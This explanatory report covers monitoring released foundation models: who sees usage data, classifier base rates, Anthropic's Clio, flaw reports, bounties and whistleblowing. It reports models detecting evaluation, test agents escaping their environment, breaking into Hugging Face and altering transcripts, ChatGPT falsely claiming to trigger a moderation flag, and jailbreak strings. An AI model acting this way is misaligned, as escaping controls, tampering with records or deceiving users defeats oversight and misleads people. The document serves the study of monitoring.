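# Monitoring Foundation Models After Release and Reporting to Government

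## What can be learned after a model is released, and who can learn it

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many applications. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are many that anyone can download. The term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model". The company that trains a model is its developer, the company that runs it on servers is its host, and a company that builds it into a product, such as a language course or a recruitment tool, is a deployer. One company can be all three.

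Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information on a released model's use, faults and effects in order to act on it. An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour, use or security contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the event is an incident if the user takes the dose and a near miss if a pharmacist catches the mistake first.

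Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that "AI incident" still lacks a clear definition and that each public incident database applies its own criteria, so counts from two databases are hard to compare. They collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants and reviewed 87 papers for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests models under agreements with developers.

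### Why tests before release cannot predict everything

Developers now commonly test a model's capabilities and risks before they release it, mostly in controlled settings, but the results carry over imperfectly to ordinary use. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Rao and colleagues also point to models that detected they were being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in ordinary use. Testers also have to guess who will use the model. One workshop participant remarked that the stakes depend on whether the users are children, doctors or people caring for the elderly.

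Connected tools change what a model can do. With access to a payment system, for example, a model can make a bank transfer instead of only suggesting one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) judges the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for the most advanced systems, because their capabilities depend on how people prompt them, which tools they connect and what other software is involved.

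Large-scale use reveals faults that testing is likely to miss. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a developer that runs 100,000 test conversations has roughly a 10% chance of seeing it even once. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases in that time. Scale also creates harms that no single conversation contains. If one employer uses a biased tool to sort job applications, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, but if most employers use tools built on the same model, the same applicant may be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

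### Three kinds of information, and why they need linking

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort what one can learn after release into three kinds:

- **Model integration and usage:** which products contain the model, which industries adopt it and how heavily they use it. Hosts usually hold this.
- **Application usage:** what people do with a particular product, as logs, user feedback or field tests show it. Deployers usually hold this.
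- **Impacts and incidents:** what happens to people and society as a result, including near misses. This often comes from outside the supply chain altogether, through surveys, complaints, economic statistics or journalism.

CV screening, one of their examples, shows why none of these is much use alone. An employment agency might notice that applicants with certain names get fewer interviews across a sector. That is impact information, but it doesn't show whether recruiters are biased, the applicants differ in experience, or the screening software is at fault.

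The deployer's records help narrow down the source of the harm. They contain the CVs, the instructions that the software gave the model, the resulting ranking and the recruiter's decision. An investigator can rerun a CV with only the name changed. If the ranking changes consistently across many CVs, the software is contributing to the harm. But the investigator still cannot tell whether the bias comes from the model or from something the deployer added, such as a badly worded instruction or a filter.

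To trace a gap in how a recruitment product treats applicants, investigators need to know which model and version it used, and which other recruitment products used the same one. If three products with different instructions but the same model show the same gap, the model is probably the source, and a correction by its developer could help applicants to all three. If only one product shows the gap, it makes sense to look first at its deployer. A gap that appears in the week of a model update may also point to the model, but investigators can make that connection only if they know the date of the update.

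*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats disclosure of supply-chain relationships as an obligation for developers, since researchers, regulators and affected people otherwise cannot work out whom to ask. An obvious objection is that a list of customers by sector would be valuable to competitors. The paper accepts that some of this information may have to go to regulators or certification bodies instead of the public.

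The CV case also bears on how broad monitoring should be. Rao and colleagues limit their definition of monitoring to the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, leaving out adoption and wider social indicators to keep the subject manageable. That scope is sensible for engineers checking whether a product works, but it would miss the applicant who is rejected everywhere, because that harm is visible only across the whole sector.

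### Who sees what

**A developer with its own chatbot** can see about as much as anyone, because it also hosts and deploys the model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keeps what people type and what the model answers in its consumer apps. These records don't cover what happens after a conversation, so the developer can see that someone asked for advice on a lease but not whether they signed it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, in work that Rao and colleagues cite, that their tool for analysing conversations cannot definitively establish what a user intended.

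**A model on another company's cloud** is a more complicated case, and the rules changed repeatedly in 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. Under the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in force in April, AWS stored no prompts or outputs, and a developer might receive at most anonymised statistics from automatic classifiers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described a new condition for using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on Bedrock in June. Customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. Customers objected, as many had chosen Bedrock because the developer never saw their data. One German user called the change a deal breaker.

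That arrangement had ended by late November. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS itself then kept Claude Fable traffic for up to 30 days, could review it, and shared none of the content with Anthropic. The retention rules for Claude models from before Fable 5 did not change, and AWS retained nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft's own staff and software analyse prompts and outputs for abuse on its cloud, and certain customers can apply to have that monitoring modified.

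Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives a reason for retaining users' exchanges with a model, which is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. For example, a person planning a cyberattack can split it into steps that each look harmless. Under "zero data retention", which many regulated businesses prefer, the provider analyses each exchange and then discards it, making such patterns hard to see.

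Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to get around this. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on the public beta of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which early customers were testing in August, sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. OpenAI's design at least lets the developer learn that something happened, while Anthropic's depends heavily on whether the customer has people to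 read the alerts and on what they do next.

**Open weights on private hardware** give the developer almost no way to learn how the model is used. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are public, anyone can download them and run the model out of the developer's sight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the developer cannot observe use, trace misuse to its source or withdraw the model. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one have to choose to switch.

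Developers can still gather some indirect evidence of how open-weight models are used. They can examine modified versions that people post publicly, or infer likely misuse from abuse of comparable models that companies host. They can also try to make the model identifiable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes training a model to give its name and version when asked, and embedding a watermark in its weights. Tse and colleagues caution that identifying marks are harder to sustain in open-weight models, which users can alter. It can also be hard to trace which models were built from which. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than two million, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier findings that the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

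Stein and colleagues point out that when someone runs open weights on rented cloud servers, the host still receives and processes usage data. But collecting information at scale becomes difficult when thousands of people run the model on their own machines.

| Case | What the developer sees | What the host sees | What the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Conversations, but little of what follows from them | Same company | Same company |
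| Claude Fable on Bedrock, November 2026 | No prompts or outputs from AWS | Up to 30 days of prompts and outputs, unless the customer has an exemption | Activity in its own product |
| Open weights on private hardware | Indirect signals only | Everything, but the host is whoever owns the machine | Activity in its own product, often on its own machine |

### Why nobody holds the whole picture

Combining the columns of the table would not give a full account either, because some harms arise from how components interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a crisis, an open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and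 a passing remark becomes a formal workplace case. Each component may have worked as its maker intended. Each maker would find nothing wrong in its own logs, and the employee would see only the outcome.

The parties could share more than they do, but they face legal and commercial obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, companies promise their business customers confidentiality by contract, and a company that reveals its own failures may invite lawsuits. Participants in the CAISI workshops had not agreed on who should do the monitoring. Stein and colleagues think governments are best placed to lead because they can require companies to share information and can act on it.

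Pooling all the information in one place would be dangerous, because broad monitoring can turn into surveillance of legitimate users. It is probably also unnecessary. In the CV case, investigators could do much of their early work using a record of which model version each product used on which date, which contains no applicants' names. They would need the CVs themselves only after using that record to identify a particular product.

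### Finding out, telling everyone and telling an authority

Monitoring means finding out what happens after a model is released. Public disclosure means telling everyone, and government reporting means telling an authority. People often confuse the three, which matters when they try to judge a developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on their openness, has seven indicators (pass-or-fail questions) under post-deployment monitoring. They assess how transparent a developer is about its monitoring, so a company that monitors its model closely but publishes nothing would do badly on them.

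*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommends sharing usage information, enabling research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. But some findings are poorly suited to publication, such as details of how people got around a safeguard, because they help others attack it.

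An authority can receive such details in confidence. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential national register in which developers would have to describe, among other things, how they monitor their models after release. According to the paper, governments at the time had to rely on what developers volunteered. A narrower channel exists in cloud computing, where AWS may file a report with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another relevant authority when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in images on Bedrock. In that case the host does both the monitoring and the reporting, and publication is not involved.

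Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report misuse statistics may give them a reason to detect less misuse. A low count of incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hard the company looked. When reporting is voluntary, the companies that share the most may not be typical.

After release, a developer's tasks come in a rough order. It monitors how people use the model and receives reports from users, researchers and outside assessors about problems it missed. It then corrects the fault or limits the damage. Finally, it discloses what the public should know and reports to the authorities what the law or an agreement requires. In an emergency the order can change, because a report may be due while engineers are still looking for the cause.

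## Monitoring how a model is used

A popular chatbot receives millions of messages a day, more than any team could read, so software does nearly all of the reading and people review only a small share. The developer decides what it wants to find out and which records to keep, then draws a sample and sorts it automatically. It sends the serious or unclear cases to human reviewers and may publish totals. Early choices limit later ones, so a company that deletes conversations after a day cannot look for a scam that unfolds over a month.

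### Choosing questions and keeping records

When staff know in advance what they want to measure, such as how many users ask for help with a romance scam, they can write a definition and have a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) apply it to every conversation. A classifier finds only what someone has defined, so to learn what people are doing with a feature released last week, an analyst needs software that groups similar conversations. Grouping can reveal unexpected uses, but it is poor at finding rare events.

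Answering other questions doesn't require analysing conversations, so users lose little privacy. Stein and colleagues suggest figures such as usage by region and how often applications give a model tools like a web browser.

The most complete record of a conversation includes the text, the account, the time, the model version and any tools the model used. Investigators who discover a new kind of misuse can then check old conversations for it. A company can instead save a label, such as "medical question, no flag", and delete the text. Anyone who steals the database then learns much less, but nobody can check whether the labels were right or relabel the conversations under a better definition later.

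One compromise is to keep only the flagged conversations, as AWS does for most OpenAI models on Bedrock. This avoids storing most users' conversations, but it also discards the harmful ones that the classifier missed, so the company can't work out afterwards how many there were.

### Drawing a sample

A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so it is the right tool for estimating how common something is, but it works poorly for rare harms. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 random conversations and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful conversations is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 harmful conversations in a billion. To bring that limit down to one in a million, reviewers would need to read about 3 million conversations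 without finding a harmful one, and they would have to recognise every harmful conversation they read.

The alternative is to search where problems are likely. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with "AI judges", reasoning models that examine past ChatGPT conversations. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear how much to delete. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without suggesting a backup, and the user lost all the data. The fault was hard to spot until the user ran the code and complained.

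Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. This signal is useful but not very strong, and it depends on users being unhappy. A user who is pleased to hear that a terrible investment is brilliant may give no sign that anything is wrong. The judges found one potential scam, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, because the judges had picked up the user's apparent distress.

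OpenAI drew these conversations only from users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models, and people who opt out may behave differently. Newer judges did better than older ones, with GPT-5 beating o3 and o3 beating o1 both at finding real faults and at rating their severity. A company that has kept its old records can therefore learn more from them by having a newer model review them.

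### Clio and the search for unexpected uses

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system with which Anthropic began to analyse usage without having staff read raw conversations. It works in four steps:

1. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
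2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, which analysts browse on a kind of map.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a billion conversations would cost about $490,000, which is affordable for a large developer. To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier.

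Clio's most convincing successes involve patterns that no single conversation contains. For example, it grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

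Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio won't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't prove that something is absent. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people use Claude for.

### Why most alarms are false

Rare harmful conversations are hard to find, even when a company knows exactly what it is looking for and has an accurate classifier. Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a billion are harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95% of harmful conversations, so it would catch 950 of the 1,000. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it would also flag one in every thousand harmless conversations, producing nearly a million false alarms.

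A second classifier can then examine only the flagged conversations. It can be a larger and slower model, as it has a million conversations to read instead of a billion. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it gives the result in the last row:

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 950 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
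| Flagged by both classifiers | 855 | About 10,000 | About 8% |

The second stage makes the flags about 80 times more reliable. That figure is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and the second may well flag a crime novel that the first wrongly flagged. Together, the two stages miss 145 harmful conversations.

The company can adjust a classifier to catch more cases, but it then gets more false alarms. How many it can tolerate depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company said followed safety guidelines more consistently. If the system wrongly judges a user to be in distress, the user gets an answer from a different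 model, which does little harm. Banning the user or calling the police on the same evidence would do much more.

Real classifiers also make systematic errors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The method treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal harms that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

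Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms. The first classifier in the example misses 50 harmful conversations among the 999 million it doesn't flag, so reviewers would have to read about 20 million unflagged conversations to find one, on average. Developers therefore have to estimate sensitivity on collections in which harmful examples are far more common than in real life. Sheahan's test of the AI judges combined real conversations with ones testers had written, and deliberately included extra faults. A classifier that does well on such a collection may do worse on cases its builders didn't anticipate.

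### What human reviewers can and cannot do

Reviewing the million flags from the first classifier at five minutes each would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Reviewing the roughly 11,000 that the second classifier also flags would take about 23 weeks. This time saving is the practical reason to add a second stage, even though 92% of its flags are still wrong.

Human reviewers can tell a threat from a song lyric, but their work means that a stranger reads what a user thought was private, and they may have to read distressing material all day. Anthropic limits this work to a small number of authorised staff, and does not automatically act against an account based only on a Clio cluster. OpenAI has said that a small trained team reviews conversations in which its systems detect plans to harm other people, and that the company may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm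 to the police.

Even when a classifier correctly flags a conversation, a small team may review it too late to prevent harm to the person in it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports on a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

Users may also believe that help is coming when it isn't. Futurism recounts a conversation, examined by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, in which ChatGPT falsely told the user that their exchange had triggered a critical moderation flag inside OpenAI. ChatGPT cannot start a human review or reach the system that flags conversations. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claim so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability.

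### Publishing totals

Totals across many users reveal less than individual conversations, but a written summary can still expose private information about someone. Clio has four protections against this. Claude omits private details from its first descriptions and again from the cluster summaries. Software discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include details that identify a 15-person business. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. These protections also remove unusual uses from the results.

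That audit is evidence about ordinary conversations, not a guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, to Clio's detailed written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of extracting private information from Clio's output, describes the final check as a language model that grades each summary from 1 to 5. Such a grader can make mistakes, and a determined attacker would test Clio's protections harder than a sample of everyday use does.

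In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in any given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. OpenAI released the estimates with *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported work with more than 170 mental health experts and a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of what the company wanted.

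The reported rate of a problem depends heavily on whether a company counts users or messages. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages indicated possible psychosis or mania, a seventh of the figure for users. Both figures can be correct, but the share of users is the better guide to how many people may need help, and a company that quoted only the share of messages would make the problem look smaller.

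False alarms can also distort a total. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier judges users with the error rates of the first classifier above. It would flag about 0.17% of them, more than twice the true share. A company that knows its error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

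Here that gives (0.166% − 0.1%) / (95% − 0.1%), or 0.07%. If the false-positive rate were really 0.12%, the same flags would give about 0.05%. When a condition is this rare, a tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate by hundreds of thousands of people, so outsiders need the error rates along with the total. OpenAI also counted signs in text, which are not diagnoses, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

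A good estimate also doesn't mean that the company's response works. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of its products. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered this release together with a report that the system meant to warn parents had failed.

### Agents and harm in a sequence of actions

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running code or sending messages. Suppose an agent opens a customer database, copies some rows into a new file and sends the file to an outside address. Each action is routine in some jobs, but together they may be a data leak or what the user asked for. To tell which, a monitor needs the whole sequence, the user's instructions and the agent's permissions.

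The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that such a monitor has to detect problems including mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. It adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Long tasks make the false-alarm problem worse. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions and a classifier wrongly flags one action in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is about 63%. Judging the task as a whole avoids much of this but may come too late, since nobody can recall a file that has already been sent. To prevent harm, a monitor must decide before the risky step, when it has seen only part of the task, and the agent has to wait for the decision. For actions that can be undone, it makes sense to review the task afterwards, which is cheaper and causes no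 delay.

Agents also weaken the signal that Sheahan relied on. Users tend to notice a bad answer in a chat and get annoyed, but they don't react to any of the steps when they leave an agent working overnight.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of a harmful plan. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the main model involved was an internal research model.

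The written record can be unreliable. Henry also reports that METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the incident, found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skillful alterations that it had missed. Newer models may also put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

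Outsiders can see little of how companies supervise their agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes giving the public regular figures on how well developers oversee their agents' actions, and includes a snapshot from Anthropic's own systems. The company plans for outside evaluators with access to its internal data to monitor such figures, which would make the figures more credible.

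### Turning internal activity into text

If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, a developer can try to interpret its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. These numbers mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them into words. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible. A close match is possible only if the description carries information about the original activation.

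Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions in their safety checks. They found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested, though neither its answers nor its written reasoning showed this.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly require a description to be faithful or even readable, so a description could sound plausible and be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Researchers can do this for a handful of case studies but would struggle to do it for every alarm in a busy service.

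According to Lindsey, Anthropic nevertheless runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This use seems fair, because a weak monitor is worth adding if it uses information the others can't, as long as the others are kept. The base-rate problem applies here too, so most alarms about rare behaviour could still be false.

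### Surveillance, no-retention contracts and open weights

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to a company analysing these conversations even if no employee reads them. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in the company. The standard reply, that analysts see only patterns across many people, is reasonable for research on general usage.

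It doesn't cover the use of Clio to enforce Anthropic's rules. For this, Anthropic switches off two of the four protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic couldn't have removed the spam network without that link. The case for this monitoring has to depend on who can see the results, what they may do with them and whether a person checks before the company punishes anyone. Anthropic has rules on all three, and Clio doesn't support analysis by location, which makes it harder to misuse against people in a particular place. But users mostly have to trust the company's account of these safeguards.

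Researchers can avoid much of the objection by asking people to donate their conversations, an approach that Stein and colleagues mention. But public collections of conversations don't look like ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues examined two of them and found that coding was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai. However, one contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had more attempts to test a model's abilities and limits.

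Zero-data-retention contracts with business customers also limit monitoring. Clio's published results leave out business customers, and its safety runs exclude certain organisations with such contracts. A low rate of misuse among Anthropic's consumers is therefore weak evidence about misuse by companies. A provider can classify each exchange before discarding it, but this only works for harms that have already been defined, and the provider can't search past exchanges for a new kind of harm. Developers that publish usage figures could at least state what share of their traffic the figures cover.

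Monitoring also misses people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Someone banned from a hosted service can switch to one of these models, so a fall in detected misuse may mean only that the misuse has moved. One company's figures therefore don't measure misuse in general. Monitoring hosted models is still useful, because people who are in a mental health crisis or get dangerous medical advice are usually talking to an ordinary commercial chatbot and have no reason to switch. For models that nobody can monitor, investigators have to work backwards from harms that someone has reported.

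## Receiving reports from users, researchers and outside assessors

A developer's monitoring mostly finds the problems its staff thought to look for. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models, so classifiers built from their lists are likely to have gaps. Users also know what happened after a conversation ended, such as whether they took a wrong dose.

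Outside reports also let a developer roughly estimate how much its monitoring misses. Suppose that in one year monitoring finds 60 distinct faults and outsiders report 40, with 10 faults on both lists. Monitoring caught a quarter of the faults that outsiders reported. If it also caught a quarter of all faults, the model has about 240 (60 × 40 / 10), including about 150 that neither has found. The true number is probably higher, because monitoring and outsiders tend to find the same obvious faults.

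### Feedback from users

Users can report a problem by pressing a thumbs-down button or filling in a form. The developer learns little from a click alone, since people also dislike correct answers. A usable report includes the conversation, what the user expected and any harm that followed. If the user was using another company's product, the report usually goes to that company, which has to add the model version and pass the report on to the developer. The developer then needs to send reports of immediate danger quickly to a human reviewer and group the rest, so that it doesn't count 200 complaints about one fault as 200 faults. Tanjaya and Pratt recommend that developers also publish how users can submit feedback, what kinds arrive and what the company does with them.

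Feedback measures whether users are pleased, which can be a poor guide to whether a model is safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It makes more sense to treat feedback as leads to investigate than as a vote on how the model should behave.

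### Flaw reports from researchers

A flaw report is an outsider's notice to a developer that a model has a fault or vulnerability. Researchers usually write one after deliberately testing the model, so they can give far more detail than most users: the model version, date, settings and connected tools, the exact prompts and outputs, and who could be harmed.

Reports should also state how often the fault appeared. If it appears in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it and closing the report. With 59 attempts, that chance falls to 5%.

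The developer should acknowledge the report, try to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and agree with the researcher on when to publish. It also has to work out who else is exposed, which can include competitors as well as its own deployers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, and many of those strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

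A researcher who finds a flaw that several models may share has to guess which ones have it and contact each company separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to the companies it concerns. A shared list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to attackers, especially as developers can rarely repair a model as cleanly as ordinary software. The centre would therefore have to restrict who sees each report until the affected companies have had time to act.

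### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The money attracts skilled people, but the company decides which flaws it will pay for, so a bounty can miss the same problems as the company's own monitoring. When OpenAI started its programme in 2023, it paid for security bugs but excluded problems with its models' outputs, explaining that these are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

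Developers have since paid for reports of some failures of model safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past classifiers meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels within about a week. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method of defeating GPT-5's biological safeguards on ten questions, but it selected the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is understandable for this subject, but outsiders can't tell what the participants found or whether OpenAI fixed it.

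### The case for a safe harbour

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often breaks the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's 2025 terms, for instance, prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures. In the logs, a researcher testing whether ChatGPT will write a phishing email looks much like a criminal who wants one. The company can close the account, which may end the study, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

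A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against good-faith research on its model. Longpre and colleagues called for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), along with a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who follow agreed rules. They argued that fear of legal action or suspension discourages research. Developers run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who takes part and have little reason to choose their harshest critics.

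Developers have good reasons to limit which research they protect. If people could protect their accounts just by calling themselves researchers, attackers would do the same. Some tests could also expose other users' data or produce instructions that are dangerous in themselves. Longpre and colleagues would therefore protect only research that follows a disclosure policy, and they suggest that independent reviewers, such as universities, could vouch for researchers or hear appeals against suspensions. These measures would address most of these concerns, but it still seems reasonable for developers to vet people before they run tests with truly dangerous outputs.

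Developers have tended to protect security research more clearly than research on model behaviour. OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy, for example, offers a safe harbour to people who follow its rules when looking for security bugs. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Researchers who study open-weight models on their own machines don't risk having an account suspended, but there may be nobody responsible for reading their reports.

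### Whistleblowing

Users and outside researchers can't detect some failures. For example, OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning wasn't running when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell a monitor that finds nothing from one that isn't running, but employees and contractors can. They become whistleblowers when they tell the company's board, an authority or the press about danger or wrongdoing inside the company.

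A useful report separates what the person saw from what colleagues told them, and gives dates and the names of documents or systems that an investigator can check. The company needs someone to receive reports who doesn't answer to the managers concerned. It also has to protect the identity of the person reporting and rule out punishment for honest mistakes.

Contracts can keep people from using reporting channels. In 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the clauses and later published its policy for raising concerns. California law now protects some AI whistleblowers, but a company's own policy can include concerns that no statute covers.

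### Public incident databases

People who don't know where to report a problem, or who get no answer, may go to a journalist, and the case may then enter a public incident database. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports, mostly from the press, and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically and records far more events than the AI Incident Database.

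A usable entry gives the date, the system, the harm and links to the evidence. It often lacks the model version, because journalists seldom know it. A developer that finds its model in an entry can look up the version and check its records. Developers can also test their models for faults that have already caused problems in a competitor's model.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from the 233 the previous edition counted for 2024.

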